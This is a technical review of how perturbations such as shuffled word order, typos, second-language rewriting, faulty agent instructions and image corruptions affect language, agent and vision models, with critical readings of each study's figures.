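A classifier may fail on shuffled text even though a reader could still infer the original order from the words. Given "chased", "cat", "mouse", "hungry", "scared" and two copies of "the", most people would guess that the hungry cat chased the scared mouse. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) automated this guess in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. Their method starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. GPT-2, an early language model, then calculates the probability of each new order, and the search keeps the most probable one if it is more probable than the current one.

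Scoring every rearrangement in full would take too long, so the method first estimates how much each one would help. The estimate uses GPT-2's probabilities for placing each word directly after each of the others in the current sentence. The method then scores in full only a batch of 128 promising candidates, and it stops after 128 steps without improvement. The result can still be wrong. In one reconstructed sentence, Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's thesis, the reverse of the original.

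The team then tested BERT classifiers, fine-tuned on normal text, on three versions of each GLUE task: the original sentences, randomly shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences rearranged into the order the search had inferred. The last column below, calculated from their scores, is the share of the performance lost to shuffling that this rearrangement recovered.

| Task | Original | Random order | Inferred order | Inferred as share of original | Share of loss recovered |
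|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one text follow from, contradict or do neither to another?) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 95% | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 95% | 73% |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100% | 100% |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 97% | 75% |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 97% | 81% |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 94% | 47% |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 67% | 67% |

(The CoLA figures are correlations multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0. The others are accuracies.)

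Whitammer and colleagues emphasize the fifth column and conclude that words without their order account for at least 94% to 97% of the original performance on most of these tasks, with CoLA as an exception. They also found no such pattern on WNLI, which tests what pronouns refer to, but that result isn't evidence either way because WNLI has only 71 items and the classifiers did worse than guessing even on normal text.

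The share of the original score overstates how well the method works, because a classifier that ignored the input would keep more than half of its score on a two-answer task. Random shuffling alone left 88% of the score on film reviews. Film reviews have the lowest share of the loss recovered, and CoLA is in the middle of the range. Recovery on CoLA can be this high because some of its unacceptable sentences contain words that no order would make acceptable, so the words alone reveal the answer. The remaining losses may be due to order carrying information about the answer, or to the search picking the wrong order.

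The table shows that a model can depend on word order even when the order carries little information. On MNLI, BERT lost 18.2 points because it had learned to process ordered text. A search through possible orders restored 13.9 of those points, which count as excess loss because the search added nothing to the input except what GPT-2 had learned about English in general.

The difference is starker in next-word prediction. GPT-2 predicted the next word correctly 38.1% of the time from ordered text. Whitammer and colleagues hid the order of the last seven words and averaged GPT-2's predictions over all 5,040 possible orders. Accuracy fell to 14.3% when they weighted the orders equally, but only to 36.3% when they weighted each order by the probability GPT-2 assigned it. However, the passages came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, so the model may have memorised some of them, which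 would make word order look more recoverable than it is.

A model without such a search can fail badly at this sort of task. According to *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), scrambling the surrounding sentence cut two older multilingual models' accuracy at filling in a hidden word by 91% to 98% across five languages.

Word order is easier to recover in some sentences than in others. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It was right 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun can be the thrower, and 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where either could be the winner. Sentences like the second may be unusual. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority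 of simple clauses* (2022) reports that word meanings are usually enough to identify the subject, and predicts that models trained on scrambled text will do well overall but fail where order is crucial.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy then used the reordering model to estimate how easily the word order of each test sentence could be recovered, and checked whether RoBERTa gave the same answer after scrambling. On SST-2 and MRPC, recoverability made almost no difference. RoBERTa's answers changed much more often when the order was hard to recover on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and COPA, where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. The evidence for the overall trend is weaker than the researchers suggest, because the interval for the estimated slope of 1.87 runs from −0.09 to 3.67, which includes zero.

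These results apply mainly to English. Whitammer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to languages such as Russian, where word endings mark who did what to whom and several word orders may be grammatical and mean nearly the same thing.

### Training on shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned and tested it on normal text. It did almost as well on GLUE as a model trained normally. The experiment tests whether a model needs to learn word order before fine-tuning. It changes the training data and not the test input, so it isn't a perturbation in the sense used here.

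*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, a reply by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), shows that shuffling had removed less word-order information than it appeared to. They compared the shuffled model with one trained without position embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position in RoBERTa's input. Shuffled training lowered the average GLUE score by 3.3 points, while removing the position embeddings lowered it by 18.6. Both averages exclude CoLA because its results varied too much.

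The gap exists partly because the shuffled text still contained clues about order. RoBERTa splits long words into several pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this splitting, so the pieces of each word stayed together and the model could learn that neighbours belong together. Short sentences also kept many of their original word pairs by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 2,000 examples of each model's internal representations to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 81.5% of the time for the ordinary model, 66.0% for the model trained on shuffled text and 50.4% for the model without position information.

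They also tested harder tasks. Shuffled training lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on COPA and another test, but by 8.1 on a group of six others. The group includes Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To identify "he", a reader must know who explained the theory to whom. On one set of these, the ordinary model scored 73.5%, the shuffled model 62.9% and the model without position information 63.1%, so whatever word order the shuffled model had learned did not help it there. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the corresponding scores were 73.5, 61.1 and 23.8.

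ReCoRD and WinoGrande, a larger set of Winograd schemas, were filtered to remove items that models could solve from shallow cues. How much word order matters therefore depends on the items in the test as well as the kind of question. It also depends on the experiment. Training on shuffled text lowered the COPA score by 1.9 points, yet in Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy's study COPA was among the tasks most sensitive to scrambling at test time. In the training experiment, the model trained on normal text scored only 61.6% on COPA, where guessing gives 50%, so the score had little room to fall. Fine-tuning on normal text may also have taught the model trained on shuffled text the word order it needed for the task.

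### Scrambled text and newer models

The newer studies don't repeat the GLUE comparison on current models, so it is unknown whether Pham and colleagues' ranking of tasks still holds. They do show that large models can often answer from scrambled text. For example, *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) shuffled every word in the supporting facts for questions that required combining two facts, and the models' performance barely changed. The paper raises the possibility that the models restore the order internally.

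Fully restoring the original order can't always explain how models succeed on scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled four-character expressions, which usually have only one conventional order. Given the same scrambled input, the models frequently explained the meaning correctly but failed to reproduce the original expression.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrupted the text of MNLI, RTE and a harder inference test by shuffling words or deleting all nouns or verbs, among other edits. In the paper's analysis of answer bias, Qwen3.8-27B lost 25.9 points on MNLI, and the share of its most frequent answer rose from 35% to 57%. On RTE, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer 99% of the time. As with CoLA, accuracy alone doesn't show whether such a model is failing at the task or rejecting text that no longer makes sense.

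Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the widest differences between tasks in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They had three models write out their reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming problems (CodeElo). They then shuffled all the words in that reasoning, left the question intact and made the models answer immediately.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
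|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 69.7% | 63.5% → 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 62.2% | 71.2% → 55.6% | 50.3% → 31.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 77.7% | 58.1% → 48.0% | 55.9% → 0.3% |

The damage to DeepSeek was smaller in subjects where its clean score was higher, as the mastery view predicts, but the other two models don't fit this pattern. OLMo had nearly the same clean score in science and programming, yet it lost 10 points in science and almost its entire score in programming. GPT-OSS lost the most points in mathematics, where its clean score was highest. The science questions offer four choices, which limits the loss, but OLMo still scored 48.0% on them, compared with 35.9% when it had no reasoning text.

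The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. An AIME answer is one whole number that usually appears in the reasoning and stays intact however the words are shuffled, whereas a program is a long text whose order matters throughout. In line with this, hiding the final answer wherever it occurred in GPT-OSS's unshuffled mathematical reasoning lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling whole lines led to losses of 2.5 to 9.6 points in programming, although the paper claims losses of less than half a point in all three fields. The experiment tests how well these models extract an answer from finished reasoning, so it can't show how well they would understand a scrambled question.

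Reordering a question can lower accuracy even when its meaning is preserved. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged school mathematics problems in Hindi and Malayalam, two languages with fairly free word order. They kept closely linked words together, moved nothing across punctuation or certain conjunctions, and had another language model check that the problems were still solvable. When simply instructed to reason step by step, all six models they tested lost accuracy in Hindi, by between 3.7 and 31.2 points. GPT-OSS-20B, the best of them, fell from 84.0% to 73.6%. Many of the errors came from attaching a quantity to the wrong person or object. Word meanings do little to prevent this mistake, since if two people have different numbers of apples, either number could plausibly belong to either person.

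## Typing errors, second-language English and faulty instructions in current language models and agents

Many people make typing errors or write in a language they are still learning when they use a language model, but few send it scrambled sentences. Researchers have recently added such everyday faults to the tests that developers use to compare chat models. They have also put gaps and errors in the tasks given to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a job over many steps.

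### Two edits on six benchmarks

In the widest comparison of this sort, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested two large models (GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and two small ones (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct) on six benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- GSM8K has mathematical word problems.
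- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
- MT-Bench has conversations of several turns, which another language model grades.
- AlpacaFarm has open requests, and another model picks between the tested model's answer and a reference answer.

Liu and colleagues made each test harder in two ways, with second-language English and with typos. For second-language English, they used a tool from *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built from records of how learners write. A language model replaces advanced words with simpler ones, then adds mistakes typical of people with a given native language, such as leaving out prepositions. Liu and colleagues set the tool to beginner level and used eight native languages, including Arabic and Spanish. For typos, they used a tool from *Evaluating Robustness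 of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, drops letters and swaps them, more often in long words. They ran it at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the last of which means seven typos for every ten words, far more than most people make.

The table shows how many points each model lost to each edit alone. The typo rate is 0.7, and the losses from rewriting are averages over the eight languages.

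| Model | MMLU, rewriting | MMLU, typos | IFEval, rewriting | IFEval, typos | AlpacaFarm, rewriting | AlpacaFarm, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |

Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score from 85.7% to 80.8% on MMLU, but from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval. Rewriting lowered DeepSeek's MMLU score by 16.4 points but its IFEval score by almost nothing. For all four models, rewriting did more harm than typos on MMLU and less on IFEval, in both absolute and relative terms. The view that robustness follows from mastery doesn't explain this reversal, because weaker mastery of one benchmark should make both edits more harmful there without changing which one is worse.

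The size of the reversal measures the interaction between task and perturbation. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 10.4 points less than rewriting did on MMLU, but by 11.4 points more on IFEval, a swing of 21.8 points. The swing is 28.7 points for DeepSeek, 13.0 for Qwen and about 14 for LLaMA. Liu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 and report no second run of the clean tests, so we don't know how much scores vary between runs, but chance is unlikely to produce swings this large in the same direction in four models.

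On GSM8K, rewriting lowered scores by 19 to 22 points, while typos at the highest rate lowered them by 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and 18 to 19 for the weaker ones. On HellaSwag, rewriting lowered scores by 10 to 12 points and typos by about 3. The typo losses in arithmetic are small partly because the tool leaves digits and number words intact. Zhao and colleagues, using the same tool in up to 12 languages, still found arithmetic among the more fragile tasks. At a typo rate of 0.7, small Qwen models fell from about 40% to 27% on a multilingual version of GSM8K. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a rate of 0.1 barely changed their score.

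The same typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points on IFEval and 0.9 points on AlpacaFarm. Both benchmarks ask for free text, so writing long answers can't be the whole reason IFEval is so sensitive to typos. Scoring helps to explain the gap, because a judge on AlpacaFarm can accept any helpful reply, while IFEval's program fails an answer that breaks one exact requirement.

Whether rewriting or typos did more harm on MT-Bench depended on the model. Rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's average grade by 0.47, and typos lowered it by 0.22. Qwen's average grade fell by 0.29 with rewriting and by 0.52 with typos.

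### Whether the edits changed the right answer

Liu and colleagues kept the original labels and scoring rules after making the edits. If an edit changed the correct answer, a model that gave the new answer was marked wrong.

This is a serious problem on IFEval. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of the benchmark for Indian languages, explains that each item stores its requirements separately from the text the model reads. If a prompt asks for a story containing the word "harbour" and a typo turns it into "harbuor", the scoring program still checks for "harbour". A model that uses the misspelled word as asked will fail, while one that silently corrects the spelling will pass. If the prompt instead forbids the word, a model could avoid "harbuor", write "harbour" and fail. Some items also ask the model to repeat the prompt, and a faithful copy of a misspelled prompt won't match the original.

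IFEval's lenient scoring mode doesn't correct for misspelled words. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), it tries removing formatting marks and the first or last line of the answer before checking again. The same paper told its model to include required words verbatim, which would make it more likely to copy a typo.

Such damage must have been common at the highest typo rate, seven typos per ten words. At that rate, at most 70% of the words can contain a typo. If the tool picked words of equal length entirely at random, about half would contain at least one, because some words would be hit more than once. The tool halves a word's chance of selection after each typo, so the real share for words of average length is probably between 50% and 70%. A prompt with three required words would then usually have at least one of them misspelled.

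In their own experiments, Zhao and colleagues put typos into the questions and passages but left the task instructions clean to avoid changing the task itself. That separation is impossible on IFEval, where the whole input is an instruction. Their tool protects numbers, so "at least 300 words" keeps its 300, but they don't describe any protection for required words.

Scoring errors therefore account for some of the 13 to 26 points lost on IFEval. Liu and colleagues report only total scores, so the exact share is unknown. Separate results for items that require certain words and items that set, say, a length limit would show it. Errors that were already in IFEval matter less, because they lower both the clean and the perturbed score and so mostly cancel out of the drop. For example, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a prompt that asked for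 the letter "o" at least six times, while the scoring program accepted only responses with fewer than six.

On MMLU, the bigger worry is that the rewriting can ruin a question. In contract law, "consideration" means something of value that each side gives, so a tool that replaced it with "careful thought" would change what the question asks. Lee and colleagues discard items whose vocabulary they can't simplify enough, such as complex questions on professional law, and have a second language model check that the grammatical changes keep the meaning. But badly garbled text can pass such a check. In one of their published examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", and a later phrase became "gives away twice many car the number". A reader can probably still work out the first comparison, but the second is much harder. Liu and colleagues print a far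 milder example, an MMLU question with missing articles and a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

The scores also suggest that rewriting destroyed information. Suppose rewriting makes a share u of the questions unanswerable, so that a model can only guess among four options, and doesn't affect the rest. A model with clean score A then loses u × (A − 25) points. On MMLU, this gives a u of 25% for GPT-5.2, 28% for DeepSeek and 29% for Qwen, which are close even though the models' clean scores range from 69% to 86%. The same calculation for typos gives 8%, 11% and 15%, so typo damage depends more on the model. We would expect this pattern if most of the rewriting damage were ceiling loss and a larger share of the typo damage were excess loss. It isn't proof, since the models could share a weakness, and nobody seems to have tested human experts on the rewritten questions.

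On IFEval, by contrast, rewriting the prompts lowered DeepSeek's score by only 0.6 points, which implies that the rewritten prompts usually still contained what the checking program required. GPT-5.2 lost 14.1 points on the same prompts, so most of its loss is probably excess loss.

### Both faults at once

Someone writing in a second language also makes typos, so Liu and colleagues tested the two edits together. They define an interaction term

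δ = (drop from rewriting + drop from typos) − drop from both

which is positive when the two edits together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. It describes how two edits combine on one task, so it is not the same thing as the task-by-perturbation interaction g. A small positive δ is to be expected. If rewriting spoils 20% of the items and typos independently spoil 10%, together they spoil 28% and not 30%, because an item can't be lost twice.

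The paper reports that δ on MMLU is close to zero for Qwen and DeepSeek but about 11 points for LLaMA and GPT-5.2. Neither large value is reliable. For GPT-5.2, the average δ calculated from the published grid of MMLU scores is about zero.

LLaMA's value depends on a suspicious clean score of 69.2%, which is identical to Qwen's. Measured from that score, LLaMA appears to lose 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate, while the other three models lose 0.6 to 2.0. On the rewritten questions, LLaMA loses less than one point at the same typo rate. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with typos in 10% of the words, and its MMLU score fell 1.8 points, from 68.0% to 66.2%. A clean score near 69% is therefore plausible for such a model, but a ten-point fall after so few typos is not. The clean score may have come from a different set-up or a copying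 mistake.

Every point of error in the clean score adds a point to δ, and LLaMA's average δ would be zero if its clean score were 58%. This error does not affect the comparison of rewriting with typos, because the clean score cancels out.

On IFEval, δ is positive for GPT-5.2 and Qwen and negative for DeepSeek, which lost about 6 points more with both faults together than the sum of its losses from each alone. The paper reports averages of 0.010 for IFEval and −0.028 for MT-Bench, but its four model values average 0.031 and −0.066. The results should be recounted before anyone relies on the claim that the two faults together usually cause a smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses.

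### Choosing an answer and following an instruction

*LANTERN* compares multiple-choice questions with open-ended writing in 12 small models, but it edits the two kinds of task differently, which weakens the comparison. Kodavali and Singh put typing errors only into multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended writing in IFEval, they changed the requirement itself, for example from no commas to no semicolons or from two answers to four, and updated the checking program to match. This label-changing edit, scored correctly, lowered performance by an average of 2.85%. These models therefore cope fairly well with altered requirements, but the result can't show whether typos do more harm to open-ended writing than to multiple-choice questions.

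On multiple-choice questions, typos in half the words lowered the 12 models' average score from 59.4% to 53.3% on MMLU, but only from 30.4% to 29.7% on the science questions of GPQA. Kodavali and Singh suggest that GPQA's difficulty masks the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so the models' scores had little room to fall.

They also describe two small Gemma models as robust on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. One scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of the words. Typos are unlikely to triple a model's score, and 7.4% is below the 10% that guessing among ten options would give, so something probably went wrong in the clean run.

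One other edit in the study has opposite effects on two tasks. Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 68.0% to 14.8% on MMLU but rose from 40.1% to 66.3% on MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories. When "None of these" replaced a wrong option instead, its score rose slightly on MMLU and fell to 19.2% on MUSR. The model evidently chooses "None of these" often on MUSR and seldom on MMLU, whether or not it is right. Kodavali and Singh link the frequent choice of "None of these" to the number of options, since it appears when questions have only two or three. This large difference between the tasks has little to do with understanding the stories.

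### Sorting short requests

Some tasks depend on so little of a sentence that even changing the word order does hardly any harm. In intent classification, a model sorts a request such as "set an alarm for seven" into one of a fixed list of purposes. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) applied four edits to 500 voice-assistant requests, with 60 possible purposes. They focus on the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the unedited requests correctly.

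Swapping adjacent words reportedly lowered these models' scores by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and at most 6.4. Typos lowered them by 1.3 to 25.9 points. This fits the idea that damage depends on what the task needs, since "alarm" and "set" identify the purpose of a request in any order, but a misspelling can spoil the one word that matters. Swapping adjacent words also changes a sentence less than fully shuffling it does.

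The true losses are probably even smaller. With 500 requests, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so the published typo figures of 11.7 and 25.9 can't be drops in points and look like relative drops. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 359 requests right, and losing 42 of them would be a relative drop of 11.7%, or 8.4 points. If the word-swap figure is also relative, a model that starts at 60% accuracy loses a little over one point.

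Converting the requests to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models. This suggests that the requests were already in lower case, so the result isn't evidence that capital letters are irrelevant to the task.

Accuracy on clean requests was a poor predictor of how much typos hurt a model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but its relative drop with typos was about nine times that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 62.4%. However, Ganesh and colleagues tested only one random set of typos.

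### Faulty information in the tasks of agents

An agent gets information from several sources, and a fault in any of them can make it fail at its task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) edits four of these sources: the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, information from earlier in the conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. For each source, it removes necessary information, adds irrelevant information or introduces an error, which makes 12 kinds of edit.

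They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and applied all 12 kinds of edit to them. APEX-Agents tests professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit for partly correct results. Toolathlon tests long jobs across several software applications, and scores each only as completed or failed. One language model chose and wrote the edits, and another rejected any that changed the goal, made the task unsolvable or altered more than one place. When an edit removed something essential, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked.

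In one APEX-Agents task, a company valued at 17.1 times its earnings buys another, which earns $466 million, for 4.5 times its earnings. The value added is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent. The agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure that its plan mentioned, and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million. Because the agent could still have found the 17.1, the ceiling did not change, and the whole loss was excess loss.

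All ten models in the study did worse after the edits. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative drop of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). Five of the models have separate results for each kind of edit. On APEX-Agents, faults in the procedures did the most damage of the four places, and irrelevant additions did the most of the three kinds of fault. On Toolathlon, the most damaging place was the user's request and the most damaging fault was missing information. Both Toolathlon results come mainly from removing information from the request, which was far more harmful than any other combination of place and fault. The damage on APEX-Agents was spread over several combinations.

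Xu and colleagues don't test why the benchmarks differ, but the difference probably comes from the kind of work involved. The evidence for a legal or financial judgement is scattered over many documents, and the procedure guides the agent's search for it. In another of their cases, a misleading plan pointed the agent to an internal policy note. The agent read a draft legal memo, never opened the final version and gave the wrong advice. Extra material could do similar harm by sending the agent to the wrong documents. A software job depends more on details that perhaps only the user knows, such as which file to change, and one wrong detail fails the whole job. The agent could recover by asking, but agents seldom notice that anything is missing. In 27 of 30 failures on tasks that it had completed without the edit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never remarked that anything might be wrong.

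The ranking of the three kinds of fault also depends on how strong the team made each one. The instructions for irrelevant additions to a request or procedure called for at least 300 extra words. The instructions for errors mostly called for misspellings, changed capitals and slightly wrong names, which the agent could still understand. More serious errors might have changed the ranking. Since APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, the language model invented them before perturbing them. Unless the clean runs also included the invented text, part of the measured effect comes from adding a conversation rather than from perturbing it.

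The edits in the experiment had to preserve the goal, but one of the paper's examples seems to break this rule. It replaces "main" with "release" as the branch of a software project that the user wants to modify, so an agent that modifies "release" has done what the user asked.

If one kind of edit hurt performance on a task, the others tended to hurt it too. After adjustment for clean performance and for the model, the damage that two edits did to individual tasks had a correlation of 0.45 when the edits shared the place of the fault, 0.37 when they shared the kind of fault, and 0.39 when they shared neither. Xu and colleagues conclude that the place matters more than the kind, but the interval for the difference of 0.08 starts at about zero. The 0.39 may be more important, because it implies that some tasks are fragile in general, apart from any sensitivity to particular edits.

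More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their scores, as the mastery view predicts, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of that score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% on APEX-Agents but 28.1% on Toolathlon.

Small samples make all these percentages uncertain, particularly on Toolathlon, where each clean score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks. The model with the lowest clean score there completed three tasks (12%), and its relative drop is 41%. If it had completed one more clean task, the drop would have been 56%.

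## Corrupted images across vision tasks

Blur or noise usually leaves the subject of a photograph recognisable, but many vision systems have to do more than name it. Image classification gives the picture one label. Object detection draws a box around each object and names it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road or sky. One trained network can be the starting point for all three tasks, so researchers can corrupt the pictures in the same way for each task and compare how much performance drops.

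### One network, two tasks

The shared part of such a system is called the backbone. Engineers usually train it to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then attach a smaller network, the head, which turns the backbone's output into boxes or pixel labels. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) compared detection and segmentation systems built this way. They used ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions that software can apply to any picture, in four groups: noise (random specks), blur, weather (such as snow) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression).

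In the first experiment, the backbone was frozen and only the head was trained. The table gives relative drops. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. ANT and DeepAug+ are hardened versions of it, meaning their ImageNet training included artificially altered pictures. Swin-T is a transformer of similar size, without hardening.

| Frozen backbone | Detection, noise | Detection, blur | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, blur |
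|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 44.0% | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| ANT | 21.9% | 39.3% | 17.8% | 23.4% |
| DeepAug+ | 16.4% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| Swin-T | 18.0% | 38.2% | 13.6% | 23.5% |

With the ordinary ResNet-50, blur hurt detection more than noise did, but noise hurt segmentation more. Neither a task's general fragility nor its clean score can produce such a reversal. With ANT and Swin-T, blur was worse on both tasks, but task and corruption still interacted. For every backbone, the loss from blur minus the loss from noise was 10 to 27 points higher on detection than on segmentation.

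The table also suggests that most of the segmentation loss under noise was avoidable. ANT lost 18% while the ordinary network lost 49%, so the noisy images must still have contained much of the information the task required, unless hardening had sharply lowered its clean score.

However, the two tasks differed in more than what the model had to predict. Detection used everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, a Mask R-CNN head and a score based on boxes. Segmentation used scenes from the ADE20K dataset, a UperNet head and a score based on pixels. The differences in dataset, head or score could each have caused part of the interaction.

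*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019), a different study, supports the result for segmentation. It applied 19 corruptions to street scenes. Its system with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 76.6 on clean images, an average of 59.0 under five kinds of blur, and an average of 17.1 under five kinds of noise, even with the two strongest noise levels excluded. But there is no common scale for the strength of blur and noise, and the study did not test detection, so the result can't show that segmentation is more sensitive to noise than other tasks are.

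Kamann and Rother also report that segmentation networks with higher clean scores were usually more robust, as the mastery view predicts. GSCNN was an exception. Of the 12 networks in their main comparison, it had the highest clean score (80.9) and the highest score in fog (67.9), but the lowest scores under Gaussian noise (5.5) and impulse noise (2.6). DilatedNet scored 15.6 under Gaussian noise, despite a clean score of only 68.6. The Dense Prediction Cell, a component that an automated search had selected for its clean performance, also made networks considerably less robust.

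### Whether robustness carries over to a new task

Freezing the backbone is unusual in practice, because training the whole system for the new task normally gives better clean scores. When Yamada and Otani trained the whole system, Swin-T had the smallest relative drop in both detection and segmentation, although DeepAug+ had been the most robust on ImageNet. ANT was already slightly behind Swin-T on ImageNet. The two hardened networks, DeepAug+ and ANT, still beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on both new tasks.

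On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the ordinary network had the smallest drop. This is surprising because CIFAR-10 is a classification task like ImageNet, so one might expect robustness to carry over to it more easily than to detection.

Yamada and Otani suggest that full training overwrites the weights that hardening produced but leaves the network's architecture unchanged. They partly tested this by training a backbone hardened with another method, PRIME, at three speeds. Slower training, which changes the weights less, led to smaller relative drops but also to lower clean scores, so some of the effect may come from incomplete learning. The comparison with Swin-T doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because they trained Swin-T with different settings.

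Another option is to harden the system while it learns the new task. Yamada and Otani tried this by adding PRIME's altered pictures to the second stage of training:

| Task | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, ordinary training | 36.4 | 28.3 | 22.3% |
| Detection, altered pictures | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.2% |
| Segmentation, ordinary training | 40.6 | 28.6 | 29.7% |
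| Segmentation, altered pictures | 40.9 | 30.6 | 25.3% |

Under corruption, the altered pictures improved segmentation by 2 points but worsened detection by 3.5 points. Detection's relative drop still shrank, because detection fell even further on clean pictures. A reader who saw only the relative drops would think the method had helped both tasks.

They also tested four ResNet-50 networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning they learned from images with small changes chosen to cause errors. The size of these changes differed across the four networks. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the network trained against the smallest changes lost the least accuracy. After full training for detection or segmentation, the same network had the largest relative drop in performance of the four.

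In Yamada and Otani's results, stronger adversarial training went with smaller relative drops on the new tasks, although also with lower scores on clean images. It is therefore strange that they conclude adversarial training doesn't help robustness carry over. The safer conclusion is that the ranking of networks on corrupted ImageNet images can reverse on another task.

The networks in these experiments are several years old, but the experiments are still useful here because they keep the backbone fixed while changing the task.

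### The same model with different questions

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, so a tester can change the task without attaching a new head or retraining. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with publicly available weights on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench mostly asks about what the picture shows, while MMMU-Pro asks university-level questions in subjects from art to economics, with ten options each. The researchers applied 42 corruptions at three strengths and 7 that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

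The next table shows average accuracy drops for the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning. (The first three rows are averages calculated from their results for individual models and model families.)

| Corruption | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | 30.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Elastic distortion, strong | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, strong | 11.7 | 9.0 |
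| Upside-down picture | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, mild | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirrored picture | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The models scored about 88% on clean MMBench and 36% on clean MMMU-Pro, so scores could fall further on MMBench, but this can't fully explain the pattern. Inverting the colours and strong zoom blur did nearly equal damage on MMBench, while zoom blur did more than six times as much damage as inversion on MMMU-Pro. Dividing each benchmark's score drops by its clean score would leave those ratios unchanged. Inversion also did more damage than mild glass blur on MMBench but less on MMMU-Pro.

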